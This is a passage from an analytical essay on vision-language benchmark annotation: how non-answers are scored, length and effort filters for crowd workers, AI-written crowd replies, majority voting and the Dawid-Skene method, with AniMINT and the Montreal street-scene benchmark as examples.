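Liang and colleagues also claim that a model should share people's uncertainty. That depends on whether the label records a fact about the item, the designer's intention, or people's interpretation.

When a label records a fact, such as how many times a password box shook, a model that can count three shakes should answer "three", even if half the annotators lost count. It should abstain (decline to answer or say that it is unsure) when the recording doesn't contain the answer, perhaps because a menu covers the box. The number of annotators who answered "I don't know" is only indirect evidence that the answer is missing.

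An annotator's "I don't know" is also weak evidence about intention, since a novice's confusion doesn't change what the designer meant. But a model's "I don't know" may be justified by its input. A shaking window could mean "wrong password" or "here I am", and a model shown only the window has no way to distinguish them. If the input also includes what the user just did, the model can reasonably choose one.

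AniMINT's argument works best for interpretation, but even there it needs a correction. The right answer for clip A is roughly that 70 per cent of users take the shake as a rejection and 30 per cent don't know what it means. To give that answer, a model has to predict other people's uncertainty, but it can be completely confident itself, much as a pollster can be certain that voters are divided. If it replied only "I don't know", it would match three workers and disagree with the other seven.

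The preferable behaviour also depends on how the model is used. When Liang and colleagues built AniMINT, they were thinking partly of AI agents that operate software on a user's behalf. An agent that recognises a failed login should try again or tell the user, regardless of how many people the animation would have puzzled. A designer testing a new animation would learn more from a model that predicted that people would be puzzled.

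A rule that rewards models for matching "I don't know" answers could also reward them for failing to perceive the animation. On AniMINT's clip of a password shake, five of the nine models scored zero for interpretation. GLM-4.5V's reply was that no animation was visible, and GPT-o3's described a collapsing progress bar that wasn't there. GLM-4.5V's reply resembles that of the worker who looked away, but a benchmark shouldn't give it credit for the match.

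### Four treatments of non-answers

Researchers who keep non-answers still have to decide how to count them. The table shows four ways to do this for another invented clip, for which four experienced users write "rejected" and six novices write "I don't know".

| Treatment | Result for the clip |
|---|---|
| An ordinary category | "I don't know" beats "rejected" by six to four |
| A missing value | "Rejected" is unanimous, with four votes |
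| A correct answer in its own right | If the researchers decide that viewers can't tell, a model must abstain to be right |
| A separately reported rate | "Rejected" is unanimous among those who answered, and 60 per cent gave no answer |

Treating "I don't know" as an ordinary category keeps every reply, but it groups annotators who were confused, torn between labels or rushed as though they held the same opinion. This affects votes and also changes the agreement statistic, since two annotators who both answer "I don't know" count as agreeing. A model can also gain credit by always abstaining, because it will match some of the reference labels.

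Treating non-answers as missing is harmless if the people who gave them would have answered like everyone else, but often they wouldn't have. *What We Now Know about "I Don't Knows"* (1975) examined American election surveys from the 1960s and found that non-answers varied systematically with respondents' characteristics. In the invented clip, the missing replies all came from novices, so dropping them makes an animation that most viewers didn't understand look perfectly clear. Dropping non-answers makes more sense when researchers know they had nothing to do with the item, as when a video failed to load.

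To count "I don't know" as a correct answer, researchers need evidence that the item can't support a confident answer, and a few people's confusion isn't enough. Reporting the rate of "I don't know" answers separately requires no such judgement, so it is a sensible default when the target is interpretation. Readers can then distinguish a clip that all ten workers explained from one that only four explained. But the rate doesn't show why people gave no answer, and AniMINT doesn't report this rate.

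### Benchmarks in which not knowing is correct

VizWiz, a dataset of images and questions from blind and vision-impaired people, includes the label "unanswerable". Tripathi (2026), in *VB*, notes that many VizWiz images lack the evidence for a confident answer. Someone might photograph a medicine bottle and ask for the expiry date when the date is on the other side. A blind user can't easily check an invented date against the photograph, but "unanswerable" is true and gives them a reason to turn the bottle round. In such cases the label records a fact about the item, so even a model with extensive medical knowledge should give that answer.

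CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, has an "uncertain" label. Mushkani (2026) writes in *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* that the dataset pairs this label with reference standards from several radiologists because reading an X-ray involves uncertainty that nobody can remove. The meaning of an uncertain answer depends heavily on who gives it. A radiologist's uncertainty about whether a lung is diseased is good evidence about the X-ray, while a crowd worker's "I don't know" about the same image would mostly reflect a lack of training in radiology.

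The Visibility Benchmark, which Tripathi released in March 2026, tests whether models can tell what a single photograph shows. Each question presents a claim about visibility, such as that a room number is clearly visible. The model must judge the claim visibly true or visibly false, or abstain if the photograph doesn't support either answer with confidence. If a box hides the room number, the right answer is "visibly false", because a viewer can be sure that the number isn't visible. This wording gives a definite answer to some questions that a viewer might otherwise answer with "I can't tell". Abstaining is still right in other cases, such as a photograph in which a viewer can't work out which mailbox is the correct one.

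A model that abstains must also choose a code for what prevents a decision. The codes include an obstruction, something out of frame, bad lighting or distance, a property that no photograph could show, and missing context. Tripathi points out that different causes need different remedies, such as moving the obstruction or going closer. Annotators could use similar codes. A worker who doesn't understand an animation could choose between "I didn't see anything move", "I saw it but don't know what it means" and "it could mean several things". This would take one extra click and distinguish most of the reasons for a non-answer.

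The benchmark's main results cover 300 items, three from each of 100 sets of related photographs and questions. The correct answer to every item is "visibly true" or "visibly false", so the main results don't test whether models abstain when a viewer can't tell. For completeness and analysis, Tripathi also includes items whose correct answer is to abstain, and recommends that future releases report results on them separately. On the main items, abstaining still earns a fixed 0.25 points, while a correct answer earns the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

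That credit is too small to make abstaining worthwhile. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of being right and honestly gives *p* as its confidence. It earns *p* points if it is right, so its expected score is *p*². Abstaining is better only if *p*² is below 0.25, which means *p* is below 0.5. With two possible answers, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a model that knows the answer is one of the two never gains by abstaining. It can score even higher by exaggerating its confidence. Guessing at random between the two answers with a stated confidence of 1 earns 0.5 points on average, twice the credit for abstaining.

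GPT-5 lost points by abstaining. It abstained on 78 of the 300 items, more than any of the other eight models, and was right on 85.1 per cent of those it answered, the highest share. GPT-4o abstained on 16 and was right on 83.1 per cent of the rest. Yet GPT-4o's average score under this rule was 0.769 and GPT-5's was 0.622. GPT-5 earned 19.5 points from its 78 abstentions, while random guesses made with full confidence would have earned about 39. People could answer these items, so GPT-5 was too cautious by the benchmark's standard. But the scores don't measure whether it would abstain on photographs where a viewer really can't tell.

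### The Montreal street scenes

The Montreal street-scene benchmark offers its human annotators two non-answers on at least one of its questions. *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (Mushkani, 2025) introduced the benchmark, and the 2026 paper analysed it further. It has 100 scenes, half photographs and half photorealistic images that Mushkani made with an image generator. Twelve residents from seven community organisations labelled the scenes in French, and Mushkani translated their answers using a fixed set of rules. One to three people labelled each scene, producing 230 forms in total.

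Each form covers 30 dimensions. Some describe visible features, such as seating and vegetation, and others ask for a judgement, such as the overall impression. For some dimensions annotators choose one label and for others as many as apply. The 2026 paper separates three kinds of reply that another benchmark might merge:

- "No seating" and similar labels mean that the annotator looked and found none. Mushkani scores them like any other label.
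- "Not applicable" means that the question doesn't suit the scene. Mushkani treats it as a non-answer.
- "Cannot judge" means that the annotator can't give an assessment. It is also a non-answer, and is available only for Overall Impression.

An annotator who finds no benches has answered the question about seating, so treating absence separately is clearly right. The label set doesn't do this consistently, though. Several dimensions, including Public Amenities, Cultural Elements and Sustainability, have no option for "none present". Someone who sees no toilets, fountains, bins or other listed amenities can only choose "Not applicable", which records an observation as a non-answer. Noise Levels and Temperature Range have no "Cannot judge" option, although a still image gives only indirect clues to either, so annotators must guess or pick "Not applicable".

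Mushkani describes two policies for scoring non-answers. The first, used for the results, excludes them, so a scene doesn't count for a single-choice question if the annotators' consensus is a non-answer. The second counts "Not applicable" as a regular label that a model can match. If ten scenes have one single-choice question each, and the consensus is an ordinary label for six and "Not applicable" for four, the model is scored on six scenes under the first policy and all ten under the second.

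| Invented model | Non-answers excluded | "Not applicable" as a regular label |
|---|---|---|
| Right on five of the six; picks an ordinary label for the other four | 5 of 6 (83%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Right on four of the six; "Not applicable" for the other four | 4 of 6 (67%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| "Not applicable" for all ten | 0 of 6 (0%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

Which of the first two models scores better depends on how non-answers are counted. Mushkani warns that counting "Not applicable" as a regular label can inflate agreement, as it does for the model that gives no other reply. Excluding non-answers can hide how often a model declines to answer. Here it also hides an error, because the model that labelled four scenes where people saw nothing to label is not penalised for doing so. Mushkani therefore recommends reporting the rate of non-answers beside the score, but adds that this would have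 little value if it never changed model comparisons, conclusions about risk or decisions about revising a benchmark.

The first policy works differently on questions that allow several labels. Mushkani removes non-answers from both the model's labels and the annotators', then divides the number of labels they share by the number that either side chose. If nothing remains on either side, the scene doesn't count. But if the annotators chose only "Not applicable" and the model named a recycling bin, the scene scores zero. A model can therefore lose points but not gain any on a scene with no sustainability features. This may help explain why the 2025 paper reported average scores near zero for Sustainability, Public Amenities and Cultural Elements, none of which has a "none present" option. Mushkani's explanation, which is compatible with this one, is that evidence is rare and, for Cultural Elements,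 that cultural interpretation is diffuse.

Mushkani (2025) also compared how often people and seven VLMs gave each answer for Overall Impression. Several models chose "Not applicable" more often than the annotators and "Accessible" less often. Mushkani called this a conservative strategy that is reasonable when the visual evidence is weak but of limited use in consultations with residents.

This is hard to accept because Mushkani's prompt told the models to output "Not applicable" if evidence was "unclear or absent". A model that was unsure about a scene therefore had to use the label that annotators kept for questions that didn't fit, even though "Cannot judge" was also on its list. The 2026 paper acknowledges the difference and describes the models' pattern as consistent with the prompt. The finding shows that models and people used a label differently when given different rules for it,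 but it is little evidence of which were more uncertain.

The word "absent" may have affected other dimensions too. A model that finds no benches could take the prompt to require "Not applicable" while the annotators choose "No seating", and the model would lose the point even though it identified the scene correctly. Rerunning the models with the annotators' definitions would remove both problems. For Overall Impression, combining "Cannot judge" and "Not applicable" within the models' replies and within the annotators' replies before comparing the rates would also partly help, without new data.

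## Brief answers and the filtering of low-effort work

A rule that removes replies under five words can delete a complete answer and keep a generic one. Suppose two crowd workers watch a bottle icon fill up while an app starts. One writes "loading", which is a complete interpretation. The other writes, "The animation is a nice visual element that makes the app feel modern and improves the experience for the user," which would suit almost any clip.

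Short answers were once normal in benchmarks of model perception. For *VQA* (2015), Agrawal, Lu and colleagues collected ten answers to each question about an image and told workers to write "a brief phrase and not a complete sentence". Single words made up 89.32 per cent of the answers, which made it practical to score a model by exact matching. In *Visual Genome* (2016), a dataset of 1.77 million questions and answers about images, 57.3 per cent of the answers had one word and another 33.8 per cent had two or three. A five-word minimum would have removed more than nine-tenths of the answers in Visual Genome and nearly all of those in VQA. To judge whether workers were sure, Agrawal and colleagues asked them whether they thought they had answered correctly, with "no", "maybe" and "yes" as the options, rather than relying on the length of their answers.

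*The Color of the Cat is Gray* (2016) converted VQA's answers into full sentences like its title. The extra words repeat the question and add nothing about the image. The conversion used only the most frequent of the ten answers and, for yes-or-no questions, dropped infrequent replies such as "not sure", so the full sentences preserved less of what people had said than the original short answers did.

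Length is better evidence of effort when the instructions ask for a long answer. Prolific's *Who should I reject?* lets researchers reject a worker who wrote only a few words when the task clearly called for a paragraph. A worker who wrote a paragraph for VQA would have been ignoring its instructions. AniMINT's two questions set no minimum length, and "loading" is a sufficient answer to the one about purpose.

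### What a length filter removes

A length filter does the most harm when confused people write less than confident ones. The table shows two invented clips where this happens. In the easy clip, a bottle fills during loading, and in the confusing one, a button pulses for no obvious reason.

| What ten workers wrote | Easy clip | Confusing clip |
|---|---|---|
| The app is loading, in five words or more | 8 | 0 |
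| "Loading" | 2 | 0 |
| The button has a new feature, in five words or more | 0 | 4 |
| Something has gone wrong, in five words or more | 0 | 1 |
| "Warning?" or "error maybe" | 0 | 2 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 3 |

If the researchers remove all non-answers and every reply under five words, the easy clip loses two replies and the confusing clip loses five. The remaining replies to the easy clip still all give the same meaning. For the confusing clip, the share of "new feature" replies rises from four in ten to four in five, which makes the animation seem clearer than it was to the full group of workers.

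Both rules contribute to this. Removing only the non-answers would leave "new feature" with four replies in seven, or 57 per cent. The length rule then removes the replies of two of the three workers who thought something had gone wrong. A five-word minimum would also remove "I don't know", even if the researchers meant to keep non-answers, but would keep a longer non-answer such as "I have no idea what this is supposed to mean".

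The filter removes the answer "something has gone wrong" more often than "new feature". Statisticians call the resulting data "missing not at random" because the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself.

Recruiting more workers doesn't solve the problem if their replies go through the same filter. Only half the replies to the confusing clip pass, so the researchers would need about 20 workers to get ten usable replies, which would probably split eight to two. The published dataset would then show ten full-length replies for each clip. Unless the researchers also reported how many replies they had discarded, nobody could tell that one clip had confused people.

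Filtering out brief answers can also remove replies about the easiest clips, since people may see no reason to write more than a word about them. This wastes money but barely changes the label distribution, because the short replies mean the same thing as the long ones.

### Tests of effort

Judging effort from a worker's behaviour across several items is safer than judging it from the length of one reply. A common method is the attention check, an item to which the researchers already know the answer. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), workers judged whether descriptions matched images, in batches of 58 with three checks hidden among them. One false description, "A very tall sailboat", accompanied a picture of a woman in a white dress. The researchers accepted or rejected each batch according to the worker's score on the last 30 checks, so that no one would lose pay over one slip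 or one unexpectedly ambiguous check.

AniMINT's workers labelled only ten clips each, too few to build such a record. An extra clip with an unmistakable meaning would still have helped, although failing it would be weak evidence of low effort. Pew Research Center (2020) found that several answers that don't match their questions are a more reliable sign of a bogus survey interview than one. Outright gibberish was rare in its samples, and at most 1 per cent of respondents gave it more than once.

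Timing can reveal workers who couldn't have read the task. In *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research*, Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues (2021) studied workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), another crowdsourcing platform. They used the study's word count to estimate how long it should take, and failed anyone who took less than 70 per cent of that time. They also asked workers whether they had made enough effort, and failed those who didn't "strongly agree". This second test is harder to defend because it penalises modest workers and passes careless ones who lie.

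Workers can also get round a minimum response time. In a survey reported in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023), MTurk workers said they often do something else until it has passed. Prolific lets researchers reject a worker for speed only if the worker's time is three standard deviations below the mean. If a study takes 15 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 5, the cut-off is zero minutes, so no worker can be rejected for speed. Researchers may still leave a fast worker's answers out of their analysis, provided they pay for them.

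Identical replies are suspicious when they come from one person. A worker who writes "it draws attention" for all ten clips probably isn't watching them. But if ten workers all write "loading" for the same clip, they may be right.

Judging workers by their agreement with others is riskier. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified spammers, meaning workers who failed quality checks. One contained ratings of harmful language by 123 people, 19 of them spammers. The other was Huang and colleagues' survey of 207 workers, 40 of them spammers. The team ranked workers using two published scoring systems, MACE and CrowdTruth, and a simple measure of each worker's average agreement with the others.

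These methods often removed people who disagreed and kept the spammers. On the harmful-language ratings, MACE and the simple measure worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2 to 4 per cent of workers. On the survey, no method classified workers more accurately than keeping everyone, which was correct for 167 of the 207. Once the filters removed more than about 5 per cent of workers, the average ratings moved further from those of the genuine workers.

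Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. The rest tended to repeat the same answer rather than answer at random. Someone who always picks the most common answer agrees with other people fairly often, so an agreement filter may keep that person and remove someone who sincerely disagrees. Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding evidence such as timing and unambiguous test questions. Their study used only two datasets, both with fixed rating scales, and the original researchers may have misidentified some spammers, so the 5 per cent figure is not a rule for free-text replies.

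A statistical model can be designed to separate spam from real differences between groups of annotators. *NUTMEG* (2025) did this well in simulations, although it overestimated disagreement when there was very little and underestimated it when there was a lot. The simulations also showed that older models can make good annotators look poor when groups disagree systematically. But *NUTMEG* needs enough people from the minority group on each item, and ten workers per clip might include only one or two.

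Checking agreement only on easy items avoids much of this. Anyone who watched the bottle fill should be able to say that something is loading, whatever they thought of the pulsing button. The researchers should choose the easy items before they see the replies, because if they choose the clips on which most workers agreed, they may be treating a popular misreading as the correct answer.

### AniMINT's recruitment rules

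Liang and colleagues removed only empty or inappropriate replies, which avoids the bias of a length filter. But they accepted only Prolific workers with at least 1,000 earlier tasks and a 100 per cent approval rate. Taken literally, the approval rule excludes someone with a single rejection in 5,000 tasks. Some people who habitually write very little will have had work rejected in other researchers' studies, so the rule will have excluded them from AniMINT before they saw a clip.

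Workers with such a record can still be inattentive. Prolific asks researchers to keep rejections to a minimum, so a worker can do poor work and still have a perfect approval rate. Saravanos and colleagues found significant inattentiveness even among MTurk workers with an approval rate of at least 98 per cent and at least 1,000 approved tasks. AniMINT used similar criteria, but on a different platform.

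Workers with perfect records may also be reluctant to write "I don't know" in case a researcher takes it for laziness. The evidence for this conjecture is indirect. Huang and colleagues found that MTurk workers worry a great deal about their approval rates, because many tasks are open only to people with very high ones. Prolific may remove workers who have too many rejections.

Some evidence points the other way. Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option*, found that MTurk workers sometimes chose "don't know" on questions of political knowledge when they knew the answer, while people on two other online platforms did not. They attribute this to experience with attention checks, which teaches workers to avoid errors. The two effects are compatible if workers avoid whichever reply they expect a researcher to penalise. A wrong guess about a politician looks like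 an error, but when workers describe an animation in a free-text box, a wrong guess looks like an opinion and "I don't know" looks like a lack of effort. Nobody seems to have tested this on animations. Researchers could do so by telling a random half of the workers that they will be paid for "I don't know" and comparing how often each half writes it.

The recruitment rules may also understate confusion, because people who have completed 1,000 online tasks have spent many hours using unfamiliar interfaces and may recognise conventions that puzzle an ordinary user.

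### AI-written answers

A chatbot can write a fluent paragraph in seconds, so a long reply no longer shows that a worker made an effort. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of MTurk workers used a language model to summarise a research abstract. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) repeated the task on Prolific and estimated the share at around 30 per cent. The instructions called for at least 100 words, so a length filter would have kept the AI-written summaries.

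A quality filter might have favoured AI-written summaries, because those that a classifier labelled as AI-written kept 40 per cent of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31 per cent for the rest. They were also much more similar to each other, which matters for a benchmark that collects ten replies to see how people differ. Asking workers directly not to use AI, and showing the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy the text, cut estimated AI use from 27.6 to 15.9 per cent. Workers' own reports of AI use were unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 people whom stricter tests identified as AI users admitted it.

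These figures are from 2023 and from a task that suits chatbots unusually well. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had noticed AI-written replies. The most common signs were an AI-like style and unusually fast completion, each named by 28 of the 44. Only five had used automated detectors, none of which is universally reliable. Researchers worried about the problem were probably more likely to take part, while others may have missed AI use in their own data. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to answer parts of the survey.

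Workers' own accounts suggest that AI use is common but not universal. Xu, Zhang and Alvero surveyed around 800 people on Prolific. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, about two-thirds said they had never used a language model to answer open-ended survey questions. Nearly a third said they had used one for some of their survey work, which doesn't mean that AI wrote a third of all the answers.

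Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study by Gordon and colleagues that found a much lower figure. They found text that was probably not human in fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but in around 16 per cent of 400 responses from MTurk. Their detector had correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. Prolific funded the study, employs Gordon and has not let outside researchers test the detector.

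These figures may differ partly because the studies concern different things. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026), which Gordon co-wrote, distinguishes people who get help from AI with their answers from AI agents that complete surveys by themselves. The test of Gordon's detector used surveys that AI had filled in from start to finish, so it doesn't show how well the detector catches a person who watches ten clips and pastes in an AI's answer for the hardest one.

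An annotator who uses AI is a particular problem for a benchmark meant to record confusion. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, who could always decline to answer. The researchers chose difficult questions that AI got wrong. The questions were about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, so they resemble questions in a perception benchmark. Access to AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, whether participants had asked for the advice or simply saw it on the screen. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that such answers fell from 44 to 3 per cent and accuracy from 27 to 9 per cent.

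Suppose the three workers in the invented example who didn't understand the pulsing button ask a chatbot, and each submits its full-sentence answer that the button has a new feature. After the length filter, seven of eight replies would give that interpretation, up from four of five. A VLM that gives the same interpretation would then seem to agree with people, although it would partly be agreeing with another model.

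Liang and colleagues do not mention checking for AI-written replies when they describe their filtering. Workers would have found it harder to give a chatbot a moving clip than a passage of text, which may have protected the dataset. But the labelling page also described the user's situation and actions in words, and a worker could have pasted that description into a chatbot and received a plausible guess about the animation without supplying the clip.

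Deleting every reply that sounds like AI would bring back the original problem, because some people naturally write fluent, generic prose. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend reporting the exclusion criteria and comparing results before and after filtering. For a dataset like AniMINT, the researchers could publish every reply, flag the suspicious ones, and score the models with and without them.

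## What majority voting keeps and loses

Majority voting works best when each item has one right answer and annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose three people watch a clip and say whether a bottle icon is filling or emptying, and each has a 0.7 probability of being right. The probability that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.343, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.441. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.784, compared with 0.7 for each person alone. With five such annotators the probability is 0.837, and with eleven it is 0.922.

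The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains it for a choice between two options, one of which is correct regardless of what the voters think. If all voters have the same probability of being right, that probability is above one-half, and one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, then the majority in a larger group is more likely to be right, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

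Majority voting lowers accuracy when annotators are usually wrong. If three annotators answer independently and each has a 30 per cent chance of identifying a sidewinder, the majority is right only 21.6 per cent of the time. A vote can also be less accurate than its best annotator. If an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time votes with two people who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 79 per cent of the time.

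With more than two options, a wrong majority is less likely if mistakes are spread across the wrong options. AniMINT's three experts chose among seven purposes. If each expert were right with probability 0.7 and otherwise picked one of the other six at random, at least two would agree on a wrong purpose for about 4 per cent of clips, and all three would differ on about 17 per cent. But if the experts only ever confused the same two purposes, such as Guidance and Highlight, the majority would be wrong on 21.6 per cent, just as with two options.

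### Annotators who make the same mistakes

Annotators who work alone may still not be independent in the sense Condorcet's theorem requires, because they watch the same clip and a blurred frame or misleading icon affects them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists shared concepts and shared conditions, such as noise or heat, as threats to independence. AniMINT's experts shared written definitions and examples, which would help them apply the categories consistently but could also lead them to the same mistake.

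AniMINT's results show how large the effect can be, although the voters here were the nine VLMs. On average, a model matched the experts' purpose label on 57 per cent of clips. If the models had been right or wrong independently, at least five of the nine would have matched the label on about 67 per cent of clips, and all nine on fewer than 1 per cent. Liang and colleagues found that a majority matched it on 58.7 per cent and all nine on 18.7 per cent. The vote was barely better than the average model and worse than the best one, which scored 64 per cent. The models evidently tended to succeed and fail on the same clips.

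One way to restore independence is to consider one kind of clip at a time. Among equally hard clips, one annotator's mistake no longer makes it more likely that others erred too. But on some kinds of clip, most people are wrong. Suppose annotators are right with probability 0.8 on four-fifths of a benchmark's clips and 0.3 on the rest, which are misleading. Their average is still 0.7, but a vote of three is right on 76 per cent of clips, not 78.4. Even a vote of a thousand would be right on only about 80 per cent, because it would get almost every misleading clip wrong. Dietrich (2008) argued that no single notion of probability justifies both of Condorcet's assumptions, competence and independence.

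### When people read an item in two ways

Condorcet's theorem also assumes there is a correct option, and a question about interpretation may not have one. If 60 per cent of people think a pulsing button means "new feature" and 40 per cent think it means "warning", the benchmark should record that split, which it can't do with three annotators and a majority vote.

| Three annotators' answers | Probability | Label after the vote |
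|---|---|---|
| Three "new feature" | 21.6% | New feature |
| Two "new feature", one "warning" | 43.2% | New feature |
| One "new feature", two "warning" | 28.8% | Warning |
| Three "warning" | 6.4% | Warning |

The less common reading wins the vote 35 per cent of the time. The annotators are unanimous 28 per cent of the time, and in nearly a quarter of those cases they all give the less common reading.

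This limits model scores. If a benchmark had 100 such clips, a model that always gave the more common reading would match about 65 of the labels. No model could do better on average without information about who had labelled each clip. If three new annotators voted on each clip, about 46 of the 100 labels would change. The five best models on AniMINT's purpose question were within three percentage points of each other, or about nine clips, so a modest number of evenly split clips might reorder them. Liang and colleagues tested whether the differences between models were statistically significant, but their test doesn't allow for the possibility that three other experts would have produced different labels.

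Larger groups make the label more stable. If 40 per cent of people see a warning, a majority vote among eleven annotators returns that minority reading about 25 per cent of the time. With several hundred annotators, the minority reading is almost always missing from the reference.

Small groups can be unanimous by chance, so unanimity doesn't reliably identify the clear clips. Suppose half of a benchmark's clips are clear, with 95 per cent of people giving the same reading, and the other half split people 60 to 40. Three annotators will be unanimous on about 86 per cent of the clear clips and 28 per cent of the split ones. About a quarter of the unanimous clips will therefore be split ones.

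### Ties and "I don't know"

When no answer has a clear lead, the label depends on details of the voting rule. Suppose ten people say what a clip means, and four write "I don't know", three write "loading" and three write "error".

| Rule | "I don't know" counted | "I don't know" dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality vote | "I don't know" wins with four votes | "Loading" and "error" tie |
| Strict majority | No label, since six votes are needed | No label, since four votes are needed |

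"I don't know" wins the plurality vote even though six of the ten people offered a meaning, because those six split their votes. One changed reply can also make a large difference. If someone who wrote "error" had written "loading", "loading" would have four of the six votes left after the researchers dropped the "I don't know" answers. The label would appear to have two-thirds support, although only four of the ten people gave that meaning.

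With free-text replies, the result also depends on how researchers group the answers. If two of the three "error" replies mention a wrong password and the third mentions a lost connection, a researcher may count these as different meanings. "Loading" then leads with three votes, against two for a wrong password and one for a lost connection.

Researchers can break a tie at random, discuss the item or discard it. If they choose at random between "loading" and "error", a model giving either answer has an even chance of being marked wrong. Discarding disputed items makes a benchmark easier, though the evidence for this comes from text. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026), three people judged whether each of 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments was sexist, and they disagreed on 34.1 per cent. The strongest models were wrong on 30 to 45 per cent of the disputed comments and 9 to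 23 per cent of the unanimous ones. A model that was wrong on 40 per cent of the disputed comments and 15 per cent of the others would have an overall error rate of about 24 per cent, which would fall to 15 per cent if the researchers discarded the disputed comments.

Liang and colleagues treated split votes among people and among models differently. When they combined the nine models' answers, they recorded "abstain" for any clip on which fewer than five models agreed, as on 13 of the 38 Highlight clips. The experts' three-way splits went to discussion instead, and the final labels don't show where they occurred.

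### Votes with one or two voters

A majority vote can rest on very few people. The Montreal street-scene benchmark has 230 forms for 100 scenes, and no scene has more than three, so at least 35 scenes had only one or two annotators. For single-choice questions, Mushkani used a majority vote and excluded exact ties from the accuracy scores. The effect of that rule depends on how many people labelled the scene, as the table shows for a question that splits people 60 to 40.

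| Annotators | More common reading becomes the label | Less common reading becomes the label | Tie, so scene excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Two | 36% | 16% | 48% |
| Three | 65% | 35% | 0% |

Two annotators tie whenever they disagree, so the rule that excludes ties would drop the scene nearly half the time. With only one annotator, the same scene would always stay in the benchmark, although nobody had checked the label. The rule therefore removes some disputed scenes but keeps others that are just as disputed.

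Where annotators could choose several labels, Mushkani kept those that at least half of them had chosen. With two annotators, one vote is enough. Suppose one person ticks "trees" and "benches" and the other ticks "trees" and "bins". All three labels enter the reference, and a model that names only "trees" scores one-third because it matches one of the three labels. If a third annotator ticks only "trees", the other two labels drop out and the model gets full marks for the same answer.

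Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) had the same problem when they measured how well people did on *DynaPix*, a benchmark that shows a video clip of simulated objects and asks which of four images shows the scene at a later moment. The simulator supplies the answer key, so the vote affected only the human score that they compared with the models' scores. Of the 59 items given to people, 19 were seen by all three annotators, 30 by two, and 10 by only one. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the "majority vote" is one person's judgement on the 10 items seen by one annotator and can be a tie on the 30 seen by two. They therefore treat the three annotators' separate scores as the main evidence.

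Those scores support one of the study's comparisons better than the other. On questions about the scene one or two seconds later, the annotators scored 83.3, 100 and 83.3 per cent and the best model scored 27.3 per cent, so people clearly did better with or without a vote. On questions tied to an event such as a collision, the annotators scored 40.0, 58.3 and 63.6 per cent, and their majority vote scored 58.3 per cent. The best model scored 71.1 per cent, but the size of its lead is uncertain because the human scores vary so much and there are so few items.

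### Weighting annotators by their accuracy

A majority vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed an alternative for patient records, in which different doctors may record different answers from the same patient and nobody knows which is true. Their method estimates the observers' error rates and the true answers together:

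1. Give each item a provisional label, for instance by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with the provisional labels. For each category, estimate how often the annotator gives each possible answer when that category is the true one. Estimate how common each category is, too.
3. Use these rates to calculate, for every item, the probability of each category.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the results stop changing.

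The third step can overturn a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example with two categories, which could be clips that show an error (20 per cent of the total) and clips that show loading (80 per cent). Suppose the second step has produced these rates:

| Annotator | Says "error" when the clip shows an error | Says "error" when the clip shows loading |
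|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% |
| Second | 65% | 30% |
| Third | 90% | 20% |

For one clip, the first two annotators say "error" and the third says "loading". If the clip shows an error, the third annotator has made a mistake they make on only 10 per cent of error clips. Multiplying the rates gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for "error" and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for "loading". Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives a probability of 0.11 for "error". "Loading" is more likely despite getting only one of the three votes, partly because the third annotator rarely misses an error and partly because loading clips are more common. If the two categories were equally common, the probability of "error" would be 0.34.

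The method also copes with some annotators who would distort a majority vote. Someone who says "error" 90 per cent of the time has no effect on the result if that answer is equally likely whatever the clip shows. Someone who consistently confuses two labels is still useful, because the method can learn to reverse the mistake.

These advantages over voting are greatest when annotators differ in accuracy or have consistent biases, and when each has labelled enough items to reveal them. Passonneau and Carpenter tested the method on 45 English words, with about 1,000 sentences for most of them. Crowd workers chose the word's dictionary sense in each sentence, and most sentences received 20 to 25 labels. For 42 of the words, the method gave at least 80 per cent of the sentences a label with a probability above 0.99. Each final label cost 33 cents, compared with 70 cents for labels from trained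 students.

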